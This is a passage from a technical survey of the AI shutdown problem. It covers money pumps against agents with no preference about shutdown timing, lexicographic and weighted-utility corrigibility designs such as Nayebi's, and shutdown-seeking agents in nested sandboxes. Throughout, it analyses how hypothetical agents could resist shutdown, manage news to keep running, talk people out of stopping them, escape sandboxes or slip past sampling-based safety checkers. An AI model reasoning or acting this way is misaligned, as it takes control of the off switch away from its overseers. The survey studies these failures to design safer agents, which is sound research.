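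- *Nearest known result:* For a single choice with weights suited to the environment, the guaranteed share is 1/*k*, and no neutral agent can guarantee more. Applying the same argument to whole plans gives only 1/*k*ⁿ, again with weights suited to the environment.

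## Whether incomplete preferences survive a series of choices

Philosophers often test an agent's preferences with a money pump, a series of trades that leaves the agent worse off by its own standards. Agents with no preference about when they are shut down face one money pump because their preferences are incomplete, and another because they violate Independence.

For the first, take a POST-agent that wants paperclips, and three possible lives:

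- *A*: a short life with five paperclips.
- *A*⁻: a short life with four paperclips.
- *B*: a long life with two paperclips.

The agent prefers *A* to *A*⁻ and has a preferential gap between *B* and each of the others. It starts with *A*. Someone offers to swap *A* for *B* and then *B* for *A*⁻. Its preferences don't rule out either trade, so it may end up with *A*⁻ when it could have kept *A*. If it tosses a fair coin whenever it lacks a preference, this happens a quarter of the time.

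The agent could instead refuse every trade that it doesn't strictly prefer. It would then keep *A*. But if it started with *A*⁻ and could trade first for *B* and then for *A*, it would refuse the first trade and never reach *A*, even though it prefers *A* to *A*⁻.

An agent with complete preferences avoids both losses. A capable agent might notice this and complete its own preferences. If it came to prefer the long life with two paperclips to the short one with four, it would have a reason to resist shutdown.

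### The case that gaps close

Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent with incomplete preferences can do better by committing to more complete ones. In their example, John and David share a pizza, and each can veto any swap. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John likes anchovy least of the three and David likes it most. John therefore vetoes swaps from mushroom to anchovy, David vetoes swaps from anchovy to pepperoni, and they stay stuck with mushroom.

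Suppose that over a year John and David would get 20 chances to swap mushroom for anchovy and 40 to swap anchovy for pepperoni. They could sign a contract under which John never vetoes the first kind of swap and David gives up his veto on half of the second kind. Then 20 mushroom pizzas become anchovy and 20 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni, so they eat as much anchovy as before but have 20 more pepperoni pizzas and 20 fewer mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that such commitments continue until the pair acts like a single utility maximiser.

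John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they judge a swap. If they looked ahead both times, they could accept anchovy as a step towards pepperoni without needing a contract. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge the mismatch but point out that it fits a short-sighted agent whose preferences come from a designer or a training process.

Wentworth applies the argument to shutdown in a follow-up essay, *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*. An agent could commit to causing shutdown in some situations and preventing it in others, while keeping the overall chance of shutdown the same. For example, a short life might always yield one paperclip, while a long life yields five after good news and two after bad news.

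| | Short life | Long life, bad news | Long life, good news |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Commitment | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The commitment raises the average for a long life from 2.6 paperclips to 4.4. The machine shuts down just as often as before, but now in the wrong cases, so the owners lose control of the button.

This is managing the news, which neutral agents already have a reason to do. The agent doesn't need to complete any preferences, because Neutrality favours the commitment if the agent gives up nothing to make it. With equal weights on the two lengths, an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ would give up as much as 0.9 of a paperclip for the commitment. Wentworth's example is therefore a problem for Thornley's proposal, but it doesn't show that the agent will lose its preferential gaps.

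### Petersen's choice rule

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, disputes the claim that agents with gaps must play dominated strategies, meaning plans that are worse than another available plan. He proposes a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each choice, the agent does the following:

1. It discards any available plan that it likes less than another, and any plan that it finds exactly as good as a discarded one.
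2. Among the rest, it discards any plan that was worse than another plan it could have chosen earlier.
3. It picks any plan that is left.

In the first money pump, the agent can keep *A*, trade for *B* and stop, or trade for *B* and then for *A*⁻. Ending with *A*⁻ is worse than keeping *A*, so the agent discards that plan. If it trades for *B*, it then refuses *A*⁻ because it could have had *A*. In the reverse case, it discards the plan of keeping *A*⁻.

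Petersen doesn't assume that preferences are transitive, only that they never form a circle of weak preferences with a strict one in it. He calls an agent *unexploitable* if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss, and *opportunistic* if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain even when its preferences would permit that. What he proves depends on how the agent plans:

| How the agent plans | What Petersen proves |
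|---|---|
| It takes each choice as it comes | With no uncertainty, it is unexploitable even without step 2 |
| It picks a plan and reconsiders at every step | It is opportunistic, including under uncertainty if the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards |
| It predicts its own later choices and works backwards | It is opportunistic even if those chances do depend on its plans, for example because someone is predicting it |

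Step 2 is essential in the last case, because without it an agent that works backwards can still end up with a dominated plan. For an agent that sticks to its first plan, the result holds by construction.

These theorems refute the general claim that incomplete preferences lead to dominated strategies. They leave open whether an agent that follows the rule will gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete.

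### When past choices narrow later ones

Petersen calls it *trammelling* when repeated choices shrink the set of options an agent finds acceptable, so that the agent reliably picks one of two options between which it has a preferential gap.

In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Thornley argues that trammelling won't make an agent resist shutdown when resisting is worse at every length of life. Trammelling can turn a gap into a preference, but it can't reverse a preference the agent already has. It could do damage indirectly if the agent first chose between a certain short life and a certain long one, and later decided that other lengths were possible. An agent that updates in the standard way would never do this, but a program that rounds small probabilities to zero could. Thornley says this is new thinking and that he isn't yet confident in it.

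The argument doesn't cover cases in which Neutrality gives no verdict. Suppose an agent satisfies Neutrality but not Neutrality+, and takes surviving as evidence of its own power. It chooses between allowing shutdown at once and starting to resist. It starts resisting, uses up some resources, and then discovers an unexpected second chance to allow shutdown.

| | Short life | Long life |
|---|---|---|
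| Allow at once | 2 | 4 |
| Allow later | 1 | 3 |
| Keep resisting | 0 | 10 |

If the agent had only the last two options from the start, it would sometimes choose one and sometimes the other. But it has already passed up allowing shutdown at once, which is better at both lengths than allowing it later. Petersen's rule, as he extends it to unforeseen options, therefore makes the agent always keep resisting when it gets a second chance to allow shutdown.

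An agent that knew about the second chance from the start would do the same. Petersen doesn't count that as trammelling, because allowing later was never an acceptable plan and the agent was free to pick either of the other two. Wentworth objects that this only moves the problem to the beginning, because the agent settles on a plan at the outset and then acts as if its preferences were complete, perhaps by preventing anyone from pressing the button.

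Petersen replies that the acceptable plans at the outset still matter, because they show whether the agent minds shifting probability between lengths of life. He agrees that this isn't enough to make an agent safe to shut down without Thornley's other conditions, and he had not yet worked out how an agent would behave if it satisfied them along with his rule. Wentworth has the stronger argument where Neutrality gives no verdict, since an owner who wants to stop the agent at the second choice can't do so in either version.

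Petersen also proves limits on trammelling for agents that discover new options. If a decision tree grows but offers no new outcomes, no trammelling occurs. If it does offer new outcomes, the agent can still choose among at least as many outcomes as there are *comparability classes*. These are groups of outcomes that the agent can compare with each other but not with anything outside the group. Petersen assumes that preference and comparability are both transitive, and leaves out chance events.

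For a POST-agent choosing between whole trajectories, this can be a useful guarantee. If its preferences within each length are complete, each length is a class, so the agent's choice always remains open between at least one trajectory of each length. But the guarantee is much weaker for lotteries that leave every length possible:

- Under Neutrality+, the agent can compare all these lotteries, so there is one class and the theorem guarantees only one outcome.
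- Under Neutrality alone, comparability isn't transitive. Write (0, 10) for no paperclips in a short life and ten in a long one. The agent can compare (0, 10) with (0, 3), and (0, 3) with (1, 3), but not (0, 10) with (1, 3). The theorem then doesn't apply.

### Rational agents and agents that someone can build

Thornley's main answer to money pumps is resolute choice. An agent that starts with *A* can plan to trade for *B* and stop there, and then stick to the plan when someone offers it *A*⁻.

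In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses money pumps to defend the axioms of expected utility theory, including Completeness and Independence, and devotes a chapter to arguing against resolute choice. One premise used by critics of resolute choice is that a rational agent's preference between two options shouldn't depend on the past. A resolute agent that gave up *A* for *B* always refuses *A*⁻, while one that had *B* from the start sometimes accepts it, although both face the same two options.

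A later paper by Gustafsson, *A Behavioural Money-Pump Argument for Completeness*, puts the argument in terms of behaviour. This is relevant to Thornley's proposal because he defines a lack of preference as sometimes choosing each option. An agent that sometimes accepts each trade in the pump will sometimes end up with *A*⁻. If it reliably refuses the second trade, it prefers *B* to *A*⁻ at that point, by Thornley's definition. So the agent either loses paperclips or has preferences that vary with its past.

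Thornley can accept this because he wants an agent that people can shut down, whether or not philosophers would call it rational. An agent can clearly make a plan and keep to it, and if it does, money pumps give it no reason to complete its preferences. The standard of rationality is also in dispute. Thorstad notes that some authors reject backward induction as a rule for choice over time, just as others reject Independence or Transitivity.

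This is a good reply to the charge of irrationality, but it leaves two practical questions. One is what training would produce. Training that penalises an agent for losing paperclips in a money pump could teach it either to be resolute or just to prefer long lives, since both would stop the losses.

The other question is whether a resolute agent's apparent preferences extend beyond the money pump. In his comment on Wentworth's essay, Thornley leaves open whether an agent that reliably chooses *B* over *A*⁻ in the pump would also spend resources to make *B* more likely. If it did, it would be using resources to stay running longer.

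The money pump against Completeness may never arise once an agent is deployed. Thornley points out that an agent satisfying Neutrality+ has complete preferences over lotteries that leave the same trajectory lengths possible, and he expects competent agents to face only choices between such lotteries. The gaps in the agent's preferences have their effect during training. The other money pump is therefore more serious.

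### The pump against Independence

In the earlier example of an Independence violation, a neutral agent prefers *X* to *Y* but prefers an even chance of *Y* or *Z* to an even chance of *X* or *Z*, because *Y* leads to a long life more often. Suppose the agent satisfies Neutrality+ with equal weights, and a coin flip is about to decide whether it gets *X* or *Z*.

1. Someone offers to replace *X* with *Y* for 10 cents. The agent accepts, because this raises its average for a long life by about 94 cents.
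2. If the coin gives it *Z*, it has paid 10 cents for nothing.
3. If the coin gives it *Y*, someone offers *X* in return for another 10 cents. The agent accepts, and has paid 20 cents for what it would have had anyway.

An agent that foresees the third step turns down the first offer. But it would pay up to 47 cents for *Y* if it could ensure that it wouldn't swap back. It could do this by changing its own preferences so that it prefers *Y* to *X*. Thornley recognises the danger that the modified agent will resist shutdown if resisting yields *Y* and allowing it yields *X*.

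He gives much the same replies as for managing the news, and expects agents to find it difficult and costly to modify their preferences.

Resolute choice undermines these replies because a resolute agent can bind itself without modifying its preferences or building anything. In Thornley's example, an agent can build a robot that resists shutdown after a good coin toss. A resolute agent could instead plan to resist if the toss is good. It would then pay only after a good toss, and with equal weights it would pay up to about 58 cents to resist, compared with 42 cents to build the robot in advance.

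Developers therefore need a more limited resoluteness. The agent should keep to its plan when it lacks a preference between its options, but abandon the plan if it now prefers something else. Petersen's rule works this way, since an agent following it never chooses an option that it likes less than another available one. A neutral agent following the rule might plan to resist after a good toss, but would drop the plan if the toss came up good and resisting made it worse off at every length.

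However, Petersen's guarantee for agents that reconsider at every step doesn't then hold under uncertainty. He represents an agent with gaps by a set of utility functions, and values an uncertain plan by its expected utility under each. Such preferences satisfy Independence, so a plan that is acceptable before a coin toss remains acceptable afterwards, whereas the neutral agent's plan to resist stops being acceptable after the toss. The limited kind of resoluteness keeps the agent open to shutdown in this case, but also leaves it with a reason to modify itself.

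### A reason to change without any influence over shutdown

A neutral agent can gain by changing its preferences even if it cannot influence when people shut it down. Suppose it satisfies Neutrality+ with equal weights and faces the earlier choice between exploiting, which pays $1 for certain, and investing, which pays $3 only if it has a long life. Before it chooses, its owner will announce the chance of early shutdown, which is equally likely to be 90% or 10%.

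| Plan | Short life | Long life | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always invest | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Exploit if early shutdown is likely | 0.9 | 2.8 | 3.7 |

Before the announcement, the agent prefers the second plan, because most short lives follow a warning and most long lives don't. After a warning, it ignores the odds of early shutdown and invests anyway. It would therefore pay up to 35 cents beforehand to change how it will respond.

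The owner might welcome this change, since it makes the agent more useful. The agent could make the change by adopting a narrow rule for this announcement, or by starting to weigh all its possible lives according to their probability. But in the second case, it would no longer be neutral and would again have a reason to resist shutdown.

The agent has no reason to bind or modify itself if, whatever it does, the news is unrelated to the length of its life. Each piece of news then has the same probability at every length, so the agent's total for a plan is the average of its totals after each piece of news, weighted by the probability of that news. The choices it would make after the news are therefore already part of its best plan.

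### Open questions

**How far can trammelling go for POST preferences in uncertain decision trees?**

- *Assumptions:* The agent satisfies POST and Neutrality, but may have gaps between lotteries that leave the same lengths possible. It follows Petersen's rule, including his extension to unforeseen options. The decision tree contains chance events and may grow in ways that the agent didn't expect.
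- *To prove or refute:* There is a condition on how the tree grows under which past choices never remove the agent's willingness to allow shutdown. If it would sometimes allow shutdown when offered a set of options for the first time, it still sometimes does so when it reaches them through earlier choices. The condition should permit some new outcomes.
- *Nearest known result:* Petersen proves that no trammelling occurs if the tree offers no new outcomes and contains no chance events. The second chance to allow shutdown shows that some condition is needed. His bound for new outcomes requires transitive comparability, which Neutrality alone doesn't provide, and he left chance events in growing trees to later work.

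**When does a neutral agent gain by changing its own preferences?**

- *Assumptions:* The agent satisfies Neutrality+ with fixed weights, and finitely many lengths are possible. It correctly predicts its later choices. Before any news arrives, it can replace its later preferences with any others, at a fixed cost.
- *To prove or refute:* There is an exact condition on how news, length of life and the agent's choices depend on each other under which no change is worth a positive cost. When the condition fails, a second condition separates the cases in which some best change leaves the agent willing to allow shutdown from those in which every best change makes it resist.
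- *Nearest known result:* The agent gains nothing if news is independent of length whatever it does. This is sufficient but not necessary, since an agent with only one option after each piece of news also gains nothing. The announcement example shows that lack of influence over shutdown isn't sufficient.

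## Ranking shutdown above the task

A neutral agent leaves the shutdown button alone because it has no preference about how long it lives. Designers could instead give an agent a preference for obeying shutdown instructions that no amount of work can outweigh. Decision theorists call such preferences lexicographic because they work like alphabetical order, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same.

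### Why the instruction has to change the preference

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon describe each of a robot's options by whether the robot shuts down and by what it does about its task. They want three things:

- After an instruction to shut down, the robot never prefers to stay on.
- After an instruction to stay on, it never prefers to shut down.
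- Its preferences about the task don't depend on whether it shuts down, and its preference about shutting down doesn't depend on the task.

The last requirement makes the robot's utility a sum of two parts, one for being on or off and one for the task. Let *d* be the largest possible difference in task value between two options. To guarantee that the robot obeys an instruction to shut down, the value of being off must exceed the value of being on by more than *d*. To guarantee that it obeys an instruction to stay on, the reverse must hold. These conditions can't both hold at once, so the value of shutting down must depend on the instruction.

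Unlike Thorstad's robot, this one doesn't have to care about people or treat the instruction as evidence of danger. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a robot can't learn such a preference from examples that leave out the instruction. It would just learn to favour whichever choice is more common in the examples.

The simplest utility of this kind adds a fixed bonus for doing as instructed. Suppose the bonus is 10 and each task is worth 3. The robot obeys a shutdown command if it has three tasks left, because 10 is more than 9, but refuses if it has four left, because they are worth 12. A larger bonus fails in the same way once there are enough tasks. An infinite bonus leaves an obedient robot with no reason to do three tasks rather than one, because infinity plus 9 is no better than infinity plus 3.

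Under the lexicographic solution, the robot scores each option with a pair of numbers, the first for compliance and the second for the task, and uses the task score only to break ties in compliance. So (1, 0) beats (0, 12) and would beat (0, 12,000,000), while (1, 9) beats (1, 3) because their compliance scores are tied.

Such an agent violates one axiom of expected utility theory, Continuity. Roughly, Continuity requires that an agent accept any risk for the sake of a gain if the risk is small enough. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) sets out Hausner's 1954 theorem that an agent that satisfies the other axioms still maximises expected utility, but its utilities may be lists of numbers that it compares in order.

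### When every action carries a little risk

Giving up Continuity causes trouble as soon as the robot is unsure whether it will manage to obey. Suppose it has three options before any instruction arrives:

| Action | Chance of obeying a later instruction | Task value |
|---|---|---|
| Work at full speed | 0.999998 | 10 |
| Work slowly | 0.999999 | 5 |
| Test the off switch again | 0.9999991 | 0 |

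A robot that ranks shutdown above its task would test the shutdown switch instead of working, however valuable the work was, and would probably find something else to test afterwards. The task affects its choice only when two actions give the same chance of obeying a shutdown command. If every action changes that chance even slightly, the task never affects what the robot does.

Benavoli and colleagues recognise this problem for other rules. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so a robot that ranks "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive out for coffee. They think shutdown is easier because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its consequences, for example by having a qualified pilot ready to take over from an autopilot. In their model, the robot's choice fully determines whether it shuts down, and only the task is uncertain.

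That assumption is reasonable for a robot that has just received an instruction and has a working shutdown routine. It is much less reasonable for the robot's earlier actions. Driving to the far side of a building site may weaken its radio signal, and lifting heavy loads may wear out the relay that cuts its power. A backup pilot makes shutdown less dangerous but doesn't guarantee that shutdown will happen.

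The model also begins after the instruction has arrived. Obeying earns the same top score whichever instruction it is, so a robot that could influence the instruction would favor the one that helps it do the task. If it gets more done by staying on, it has a reason to talk people out of stopping it. Benavoli and colleagues leave time out of their model and acknowledge that an agent might give something up now to influence the button later.

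The obvious remedy for the first problem, ignoring small differences in the chance of obeying, can make the robot's preferences circular. Suppose the robot treats chances less than 0.001 apart as equal. Under plan A it has a 0.9990 chance of obeying and completes no tasks, under B it has a 0.9984 chance and completes one, and under C it has a 0.9978 chance and completes two. The robot prefers B to A and C to B because it completes more tasks. But it prefers A to C because a difference of 0.0012 is too large to ignore.

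The robot could avoid circular preferences by rejecting every plan with more than a 0.001 risk of disobedience and choosing the most productive of the rest. But suppose a coin toss decides whether it gets a harmless job or a choice between idling and a job with a 0.002 risk. Before the toss, a plan to take the risky job if offered has a total risk of 0.001, which is within the limit, so the robot adopts it. If the robot then gets the choice, the risk is 0.002 and it refuses the job. It therefore has a reason to bind itself in advance, as neutral agents do.

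Designers could also keep ordinary expected utility and limit the value of work. If all the work the robot could ever do is worth between 0 and 100, and obeying is worth 1,000,000, the robot never refuses outright. It accepts an extra risk of disobedience only if the risk is below 0.01% and the extra work is worth more than the expected loss from disobeying. This is a good solution for an agent with a limited job. If the value of work has no upper limit, though, an expected utility maximiser will accept a large risk of disobedience for a valuable enough job.

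### Nayebi's five utilities

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, develops this idea of a limited task and finite weights into a full design. He starts with an impossibility result about agents that maximise the discounted sum of a single reward, which means that later rewards count for less. In the environments he considers, an agent can do three unusual things:

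- It can switch itself off, after which it always gets zero.
- It can rewrite its reward, after which it gets more than twice the largest genuine reward at every step.
- It can enter states that people consider catastrophic but that its reward function scores as positive.

The agent stays on if it expects any positive reward, and rewrites its reward whenever it can. If it must cause a catastrophe to reach a valuable enough resource, it does so. Nayebi concludes that no single reward can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' conditions in every such environment.

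This result is narrower than it sounds. It assumes that switching off always earns zero, which excludes rewards that make disobedience worse than shutdown. It also assumes that the agent values the fake rewards it would get by tampering. Nayebi's own solution also gives the agent a single number to maximise, a weighted sum of five utilities. It works because the sum includes a large reward for deferring, and because his later theorems assume the agent can't rewrite the sum.

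The solution uses Garber and colleagues' off-switch game, with messages from the robot added. In order of weight, the utilities are:

1. *Deference*: 1 if the robot waits for approval, and −1 if it acts without asking or switches itself off.
2. *Switch access*: a penalty for changing the predicted chance that the off switch works.
3. *Truthfulness*: 1 if everything the robot tells the human is true, and −1 otherwise.
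4. *Low impact*: a penalty of up to 1 for changing how achievable various other goals are.
5. *The task*: a value between −*B* and *B*.

Let *m* be the smallest impact penalty above zero. The weights *w*₁ to *w*₅ must decrease and satisfy

*w*₁ > *w*₃ + ½*w*₄ + *Bw*₅

*w*₃ > ½*w*₄ + *Bw*₅

*w*₄ > 2*Bw*₅/*m*

If *B* is 10 and *m* is 0.1, weights of 600, 302, 301, 300 and 1 are sufficient. Nayebi proves that with these weights the best policy is always to wait, leave the switch working, tell the truth and minimize impact, and to pursue the task only within those limits. The robot waits because, compared with acting alone, waiting gains 2 × 600 = 1,200 on deference and loses at most 602 on truthfulness, 300 on impact and 20 on the task, or 922 in total.

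The robot earns a reward simply for waiting, so it waits no matter how often the human errs or what each of them knows. This can make it less useful. In Garber and colleagues' first file example, the robot would lose the gain from running legacy code immediately, unless it could tell the human what it sees.

The low-impact step relies on the strong assumption that some truthful message always leads to no impact. Most useful work has some impact. If approving the task leads to more impact than refusing it, the robot will look for a true message that gets the human to refuse, because low impact ranks above the task.

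Obedience alone doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. In Nayebi's example, a perfectly corrigible robot does harm because its task is worth −2 and the human approves everything. But if the human is vigilant and shutdown is harmless, as in Carey and Everitt's conditions, the human's expected utility is at least zero.

### How much error the guarantee allows

A real robot would learn its utilities from data and plan imperfectly. Suppose its learned total is never off by more than *ε*₁, and its plan falls short of the best one by at most *ε*₂. Nayebi proves that the chance of a safety failure in a single round is at most

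(*ε*₂ + 4*ε*₁)(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)

Each Δ is the margin by which the robot prefers the safe choice (waiting, telling the truth or keeping impact low). With the weights above, the margins are 278, 282 and 10. If both errors are 0.02, the chance of failure is at most about 1.1%.

But the weights also multiply the errors. If the learned deference score is off by 0.001, the total is off by 0.6, and the bound rises to about 26%. Nayebi's abstract describes the error as a mean squared error, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error in any possible situation, which is much harder to guarantee.

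The guarantee is far weaker over several rounds. Each margin must exceed anything the robot could gain later by misbehaving now, which is at most 2*γ*/(1 − *γ*) times the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by *B*. The discount factor *γ* is the share of its value that a reward keeps when it comes one round later. Nayebi states that suitable weights exist for *γ* below 1/3 if *m* is 1. But the weights also have to stay in order, so the smallest margin can't be more than a fifth of that sum, and *γ* must therefore be below 1/11, which makes the agent extremely short-sighted. Nayebi suggests capping rewards for more patient agents, but a cap also shrinks the margins and can't help once *γ* reaches 1/2.

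Patience causes trouble because the robot receives its deference reward in every round until it is shut down. Suppose *γ* is 0.9, and a human would switch the robot off 90% of the time if asked now but would approve everything from the next round on. In a long game, counting only deference in units of *w*₁, waiting is worth 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.9, and acting without asking is worth −1 + 9 = 8. The robot therefore acts without asking this round so that it can collect deference rewards in later ones. Designers could remove this motive by letting the deference reward continue after a shutdown that the human ordered, much as utility indifference compensates an agent for shutting down.

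The other results for several rounds are also weak:

- *Failure*: the bound on the chance of failure grows by a factor of 1/*γ* each round. With *γ* at 1/11, the bound for ten rounds is more than two billion times the bound for the first.
- *Loss of control*: a meter tracks lost control from 0 to 1. Even without any safety failure, the bound on the chance that the meter gets close to 1 within 100 rounds is over 99%.
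- *Benefit to people*: the guarantee requires every safe situation to have an expected task value of at least *B*, the most a task can be worth, and even then it allows no error.

### Successors and verification

Nayebi includes an action that creates a new agent, which by definition inherits all five utilities. The theorem therefore assumes that successors are corrigible rather than proving it. It doesn't cover a helper that the robot builds in some other way, for example by writing an ordinary program.

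Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every tampered agent and every environment, whether the agent will ever stop being corrigible. For any computer program, one can build an agent that misbehaves only if that program finishes running. A perfect checker could then tell whether any given program ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Access to current oversight methods, such as debates between AI systems, doesn't remove the barrier. A team can still prove that one particular agent is safe, because the result only rules out a checker that works for all agents.

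A checker can do more if it looks only a fixed number of steps ahead. Nayebi's checker uses random simulations, finishes in a reasonable amount of time and reveals nothing about the agent except the verdict. But he defines a safe agent as one with zero probability of misbehaving within those steps, and sampling can't distinguish zero from a small probability. The checker in his proof passes any agent whose estimated failure rate is below a quarter, so an agent that misbehaves in one run in ten would usually pass.

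### Making shutdown the goal

Another group of proposals ranks shutdown first even when nobody has asked the agent to shut down. By the First Theorem, such a shutdown-seeking agent will try to get the button pressed, so its designers make the button hard to reach.

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) study AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner that no computer could run. AIXI's probabilities for what it will observe next can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as AIXI's estimated chance of dying, after which it would observe and do nothing more. They prove that AIXI treats death exactly like a permanent state with a reward of zero.

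If an agent treats death as zero reward, its behaviour depends on where the reward scale starts. When rewards run from 0 to 1, death is the worst outcome, and an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death. If designers subtract 1 from every reward, death becomes the best outcome and the agent seeks it. Martin and colleagues suggest that such an agent might destroy itself once it became capable enough, before it could improve itself further, but they warn that a suicidal agent is also a safety risk.

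They also prove that surviving a danger makes AIXI more confident that it is safe, because it can never observe its own death. A shutdown-seeking agent could make the same mistake about a button that works only some of the time. After a few failures, it might give up on the button and try something more drastic.

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose an agent whose only final goal is to be shut down. People might lock its shutdown button in a safe and offer to open the safe once the agent has done its work. If the agent secretly learns to hack, it will use that ability to open the safe and switch itself off, which alerts people to the ability.

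Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, from March 2026, considers the same arrangement and another in which the AI pursues the task as a second goal when it cannot shut itself down. The AI is placed inside two nested sandboxes, which limit what it can do. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, while the inner one is deliberately weak so that any worrying ability would let the AI escape it and reach an easy shutdown button. For example, the AI could shut itself down by visiting a particular web page, but only if it had gained internet access.

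These authors discuss many ways in which the idea could go wrong:

| Danger | Reply |
|---|---|
| The agent does harm so that people switch it off | Goldstein and Robinson: respond with a slow shutdown that leaves it barely running, so that good work is the quicker way out |
| It disempowers people first, so that they can't block its shutdown | Goldstein and Robinson: people might stop the larger plan, so a direct attempt is more reliable |
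| It blows up the world, or delays while it prepares | Conitzer: include speed and low impact in the goal, and make the button easy to reach from the inner sandbox |
| It helps similar AIs shut down, as evidence that they will help it | Conitzer: make the goal shutdown without outside help |
| It succeeds only after people have come to depend on it | Conitzer: use puzzles that an AI solves at once or never |
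| It wastes its time trying to escape | Conitzer: arrange things so that it soon does better by giving up |

The reply about wasted time doesn't work if shutdown ranks strictly above the task. Guessing the code to the safe has some chance of success, however small, so the agent would always rather guess than work. It stops guessing only if it gives the task some finite weight against shutdown, or if working is itself the best route to shutdown.

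Goldstein and Robinson also reply to the worry about successors. They expect a shutdown-seeking agent to build safe helpers, because a badly designed helper might get in its way. That gives the agent a reason to care what its helpers do before it shuts down, but not afterwards. They concede that the agent may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, so it may not be corrigible in the broader sense.

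Conitzer gives an informal theorem that people will never create a dangerous AI. It assumes that for every dangerous level of ability there is a lower level with four properties:

- It is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- People will fully test an AI between the two levels before they try a stronger one.
- That AI will escape and press the button immediately.
- People will then stop building stronger AIs.

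The conclusion follows immediately, and Conitzer presents the theorem mainly to show how much the idea requires. The last assumption seems the least likely to hold. Conitzer worries that people will just strengthen the inner sandbox and try again.

### Keeping promises to an agent

If shutdown is the agent's reward for good work, the agent has to believe that it will get it. Suppose it values shutdown 1% less for each step it has to wait. A job takes ten steps, and the agent thinks people will keep their promise with probability *q*. It could instead cause trouble, which gets it shut down at the next step with probability *p*. It works only if

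0.99¹⁰*q* > 0.99*p*

so *q* must be about 1.09 times *p*. If trouble is more than about 91% likely to work, even a promise that the agent fully believes isn't enough. A slow shutdown that adds 20 steps changes this, because *q* then needs to be only about 0.9 times *p*.

Both the promise and the threat may be hard to believe, because the owner would like to keep a productive agent running and will want an agent that causes serious trouble off immediately, not in 20 steps. An owner who employs many such agents has a reputation to protect, but only if later agents can find out how the owner treated earlier ones.

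### Open questions

**Is there a tolerance rule that keeps shutdown first and lets the task count?**

- *Assumptions:* The agent makes many choices, and each slightly changes the chance that it will obey a later instruction. Every task counts the same, and there is no limit on their number. The agent's preferences are complete and transitive, and it reconsiders its plan after each piece of news.
- *To prove or refute:* There is an exact condition on how later risks depend on earlier news under which some rule does three things. It keeps the total risk of disobedience below a fixed limit, lets the agent take a small enough risk for more work, and never gives it a reason to bind itself in advance.
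- *Nearest known result:* By Hausner's theorem, a rule that satisfies Independence either lets enough work outweigh any risk short of certain disobedience or uses the task only to break ties. A fixed limit on risk satisfies the first two demands for a single choice of plan, but the coin toss shows that it can fail the third.

**Can a patient agent defer in every round?**

- *Assumptions:* A robot plays Nayebi's game over many rounds with a discount factor close to 1. It keeps earning the deference reward after a shutdown that the human ordered, but not after one that it caused itself.
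- *To prove or refute:* For every discount factor below 1, some weights make waiting the best choice in every round. With small errors in the learned utilities and the planning, the chance of failure has a useful bound over more than a few rounds.
- *Nearest known result:* Nayebi's theorem, which needs a discount factor below 1/11. Without the continuing reward, the example above shows that a robot with a discount factor of 0.9 may act without asking.

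**When is a promise of shutdown credible?**

- *Assumptions:* An owner employs shutdown-seeking agents one after another. Each sees an imperfect record of how the owner treated earlier agents, then works or causes trouble. The owner gains in the short run by keeping good workers on and by switching troublemakers off at once.
- *To prove or refute:* There is an exact condition on the accuracy of the record and the value of future work under which, in some equilibrium, every agent works and the owner would keep both the promise and the threat.
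- *Nearest known result:* The inequality for a single agent, which takes its trust in the owner as given. If there are no later agents, the owner does better by breaking the promise, so an agent that foresees this causes trouble.

**Can a shutdown goal be a harmless addition?**

- *Assumptions:* Designers add shutdown as the first goal of an agent that they have already made as safe as they can by other means. People would want any agent above a certain level of ability to be off.
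- *To prove or refute:* There is a condition on the agent's possible routes to shutdown under which the new goal never raises the chance of harm.
- *Nearest known result:* Conitzer asks for such a proof and gives only the informal theorem. Some condition is necessary, because an agent too weak to escape the inner sandbox might still be able to do harm until someone switches it off.

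## What needs experiments, and what AI provers change

Every proposal so far starts with an agent that already has the right preferences, and none of the theorems shows how to produce one. A better theorem about preferences wouldn't help, because training rewards an agent for what it does in the situations it meets, and many different preferences can lead to the same good behaviour in those situations.

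A robot that leaves its shutdown button alone throughout training may have learned to avoid only the kinds of tampering its trainers noticed. What it learned depends on how the learning method generalises, which conditions such as Transitivity or POST don't describe. A theorem about the results of training therefore needs a further assumption about how agents learn, and only experiments can support that assumption.

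### A theorem that assumes how agents generalise

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, make such an assumption and prove its consequences. They treat a goal as a list of rewards, one for each state of the world. A goal is compatible with training if the agent's trained actions were optimal for that goal in every state it visited. They then put the agent in a new state where it can shut down or carry on, and from which it can't reach any state it saw in training. Rewards are never negative, and the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once.

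Suppose a robot in such a state can shut down or go to one of three rooms and stay there. Each reward is worth 0.9 times as much as the same reward one step earlier. One compatible goal gives 5 for shutdown and 0.2 per step in any room. Staying in a room is then worth 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, so the robot shuts down.

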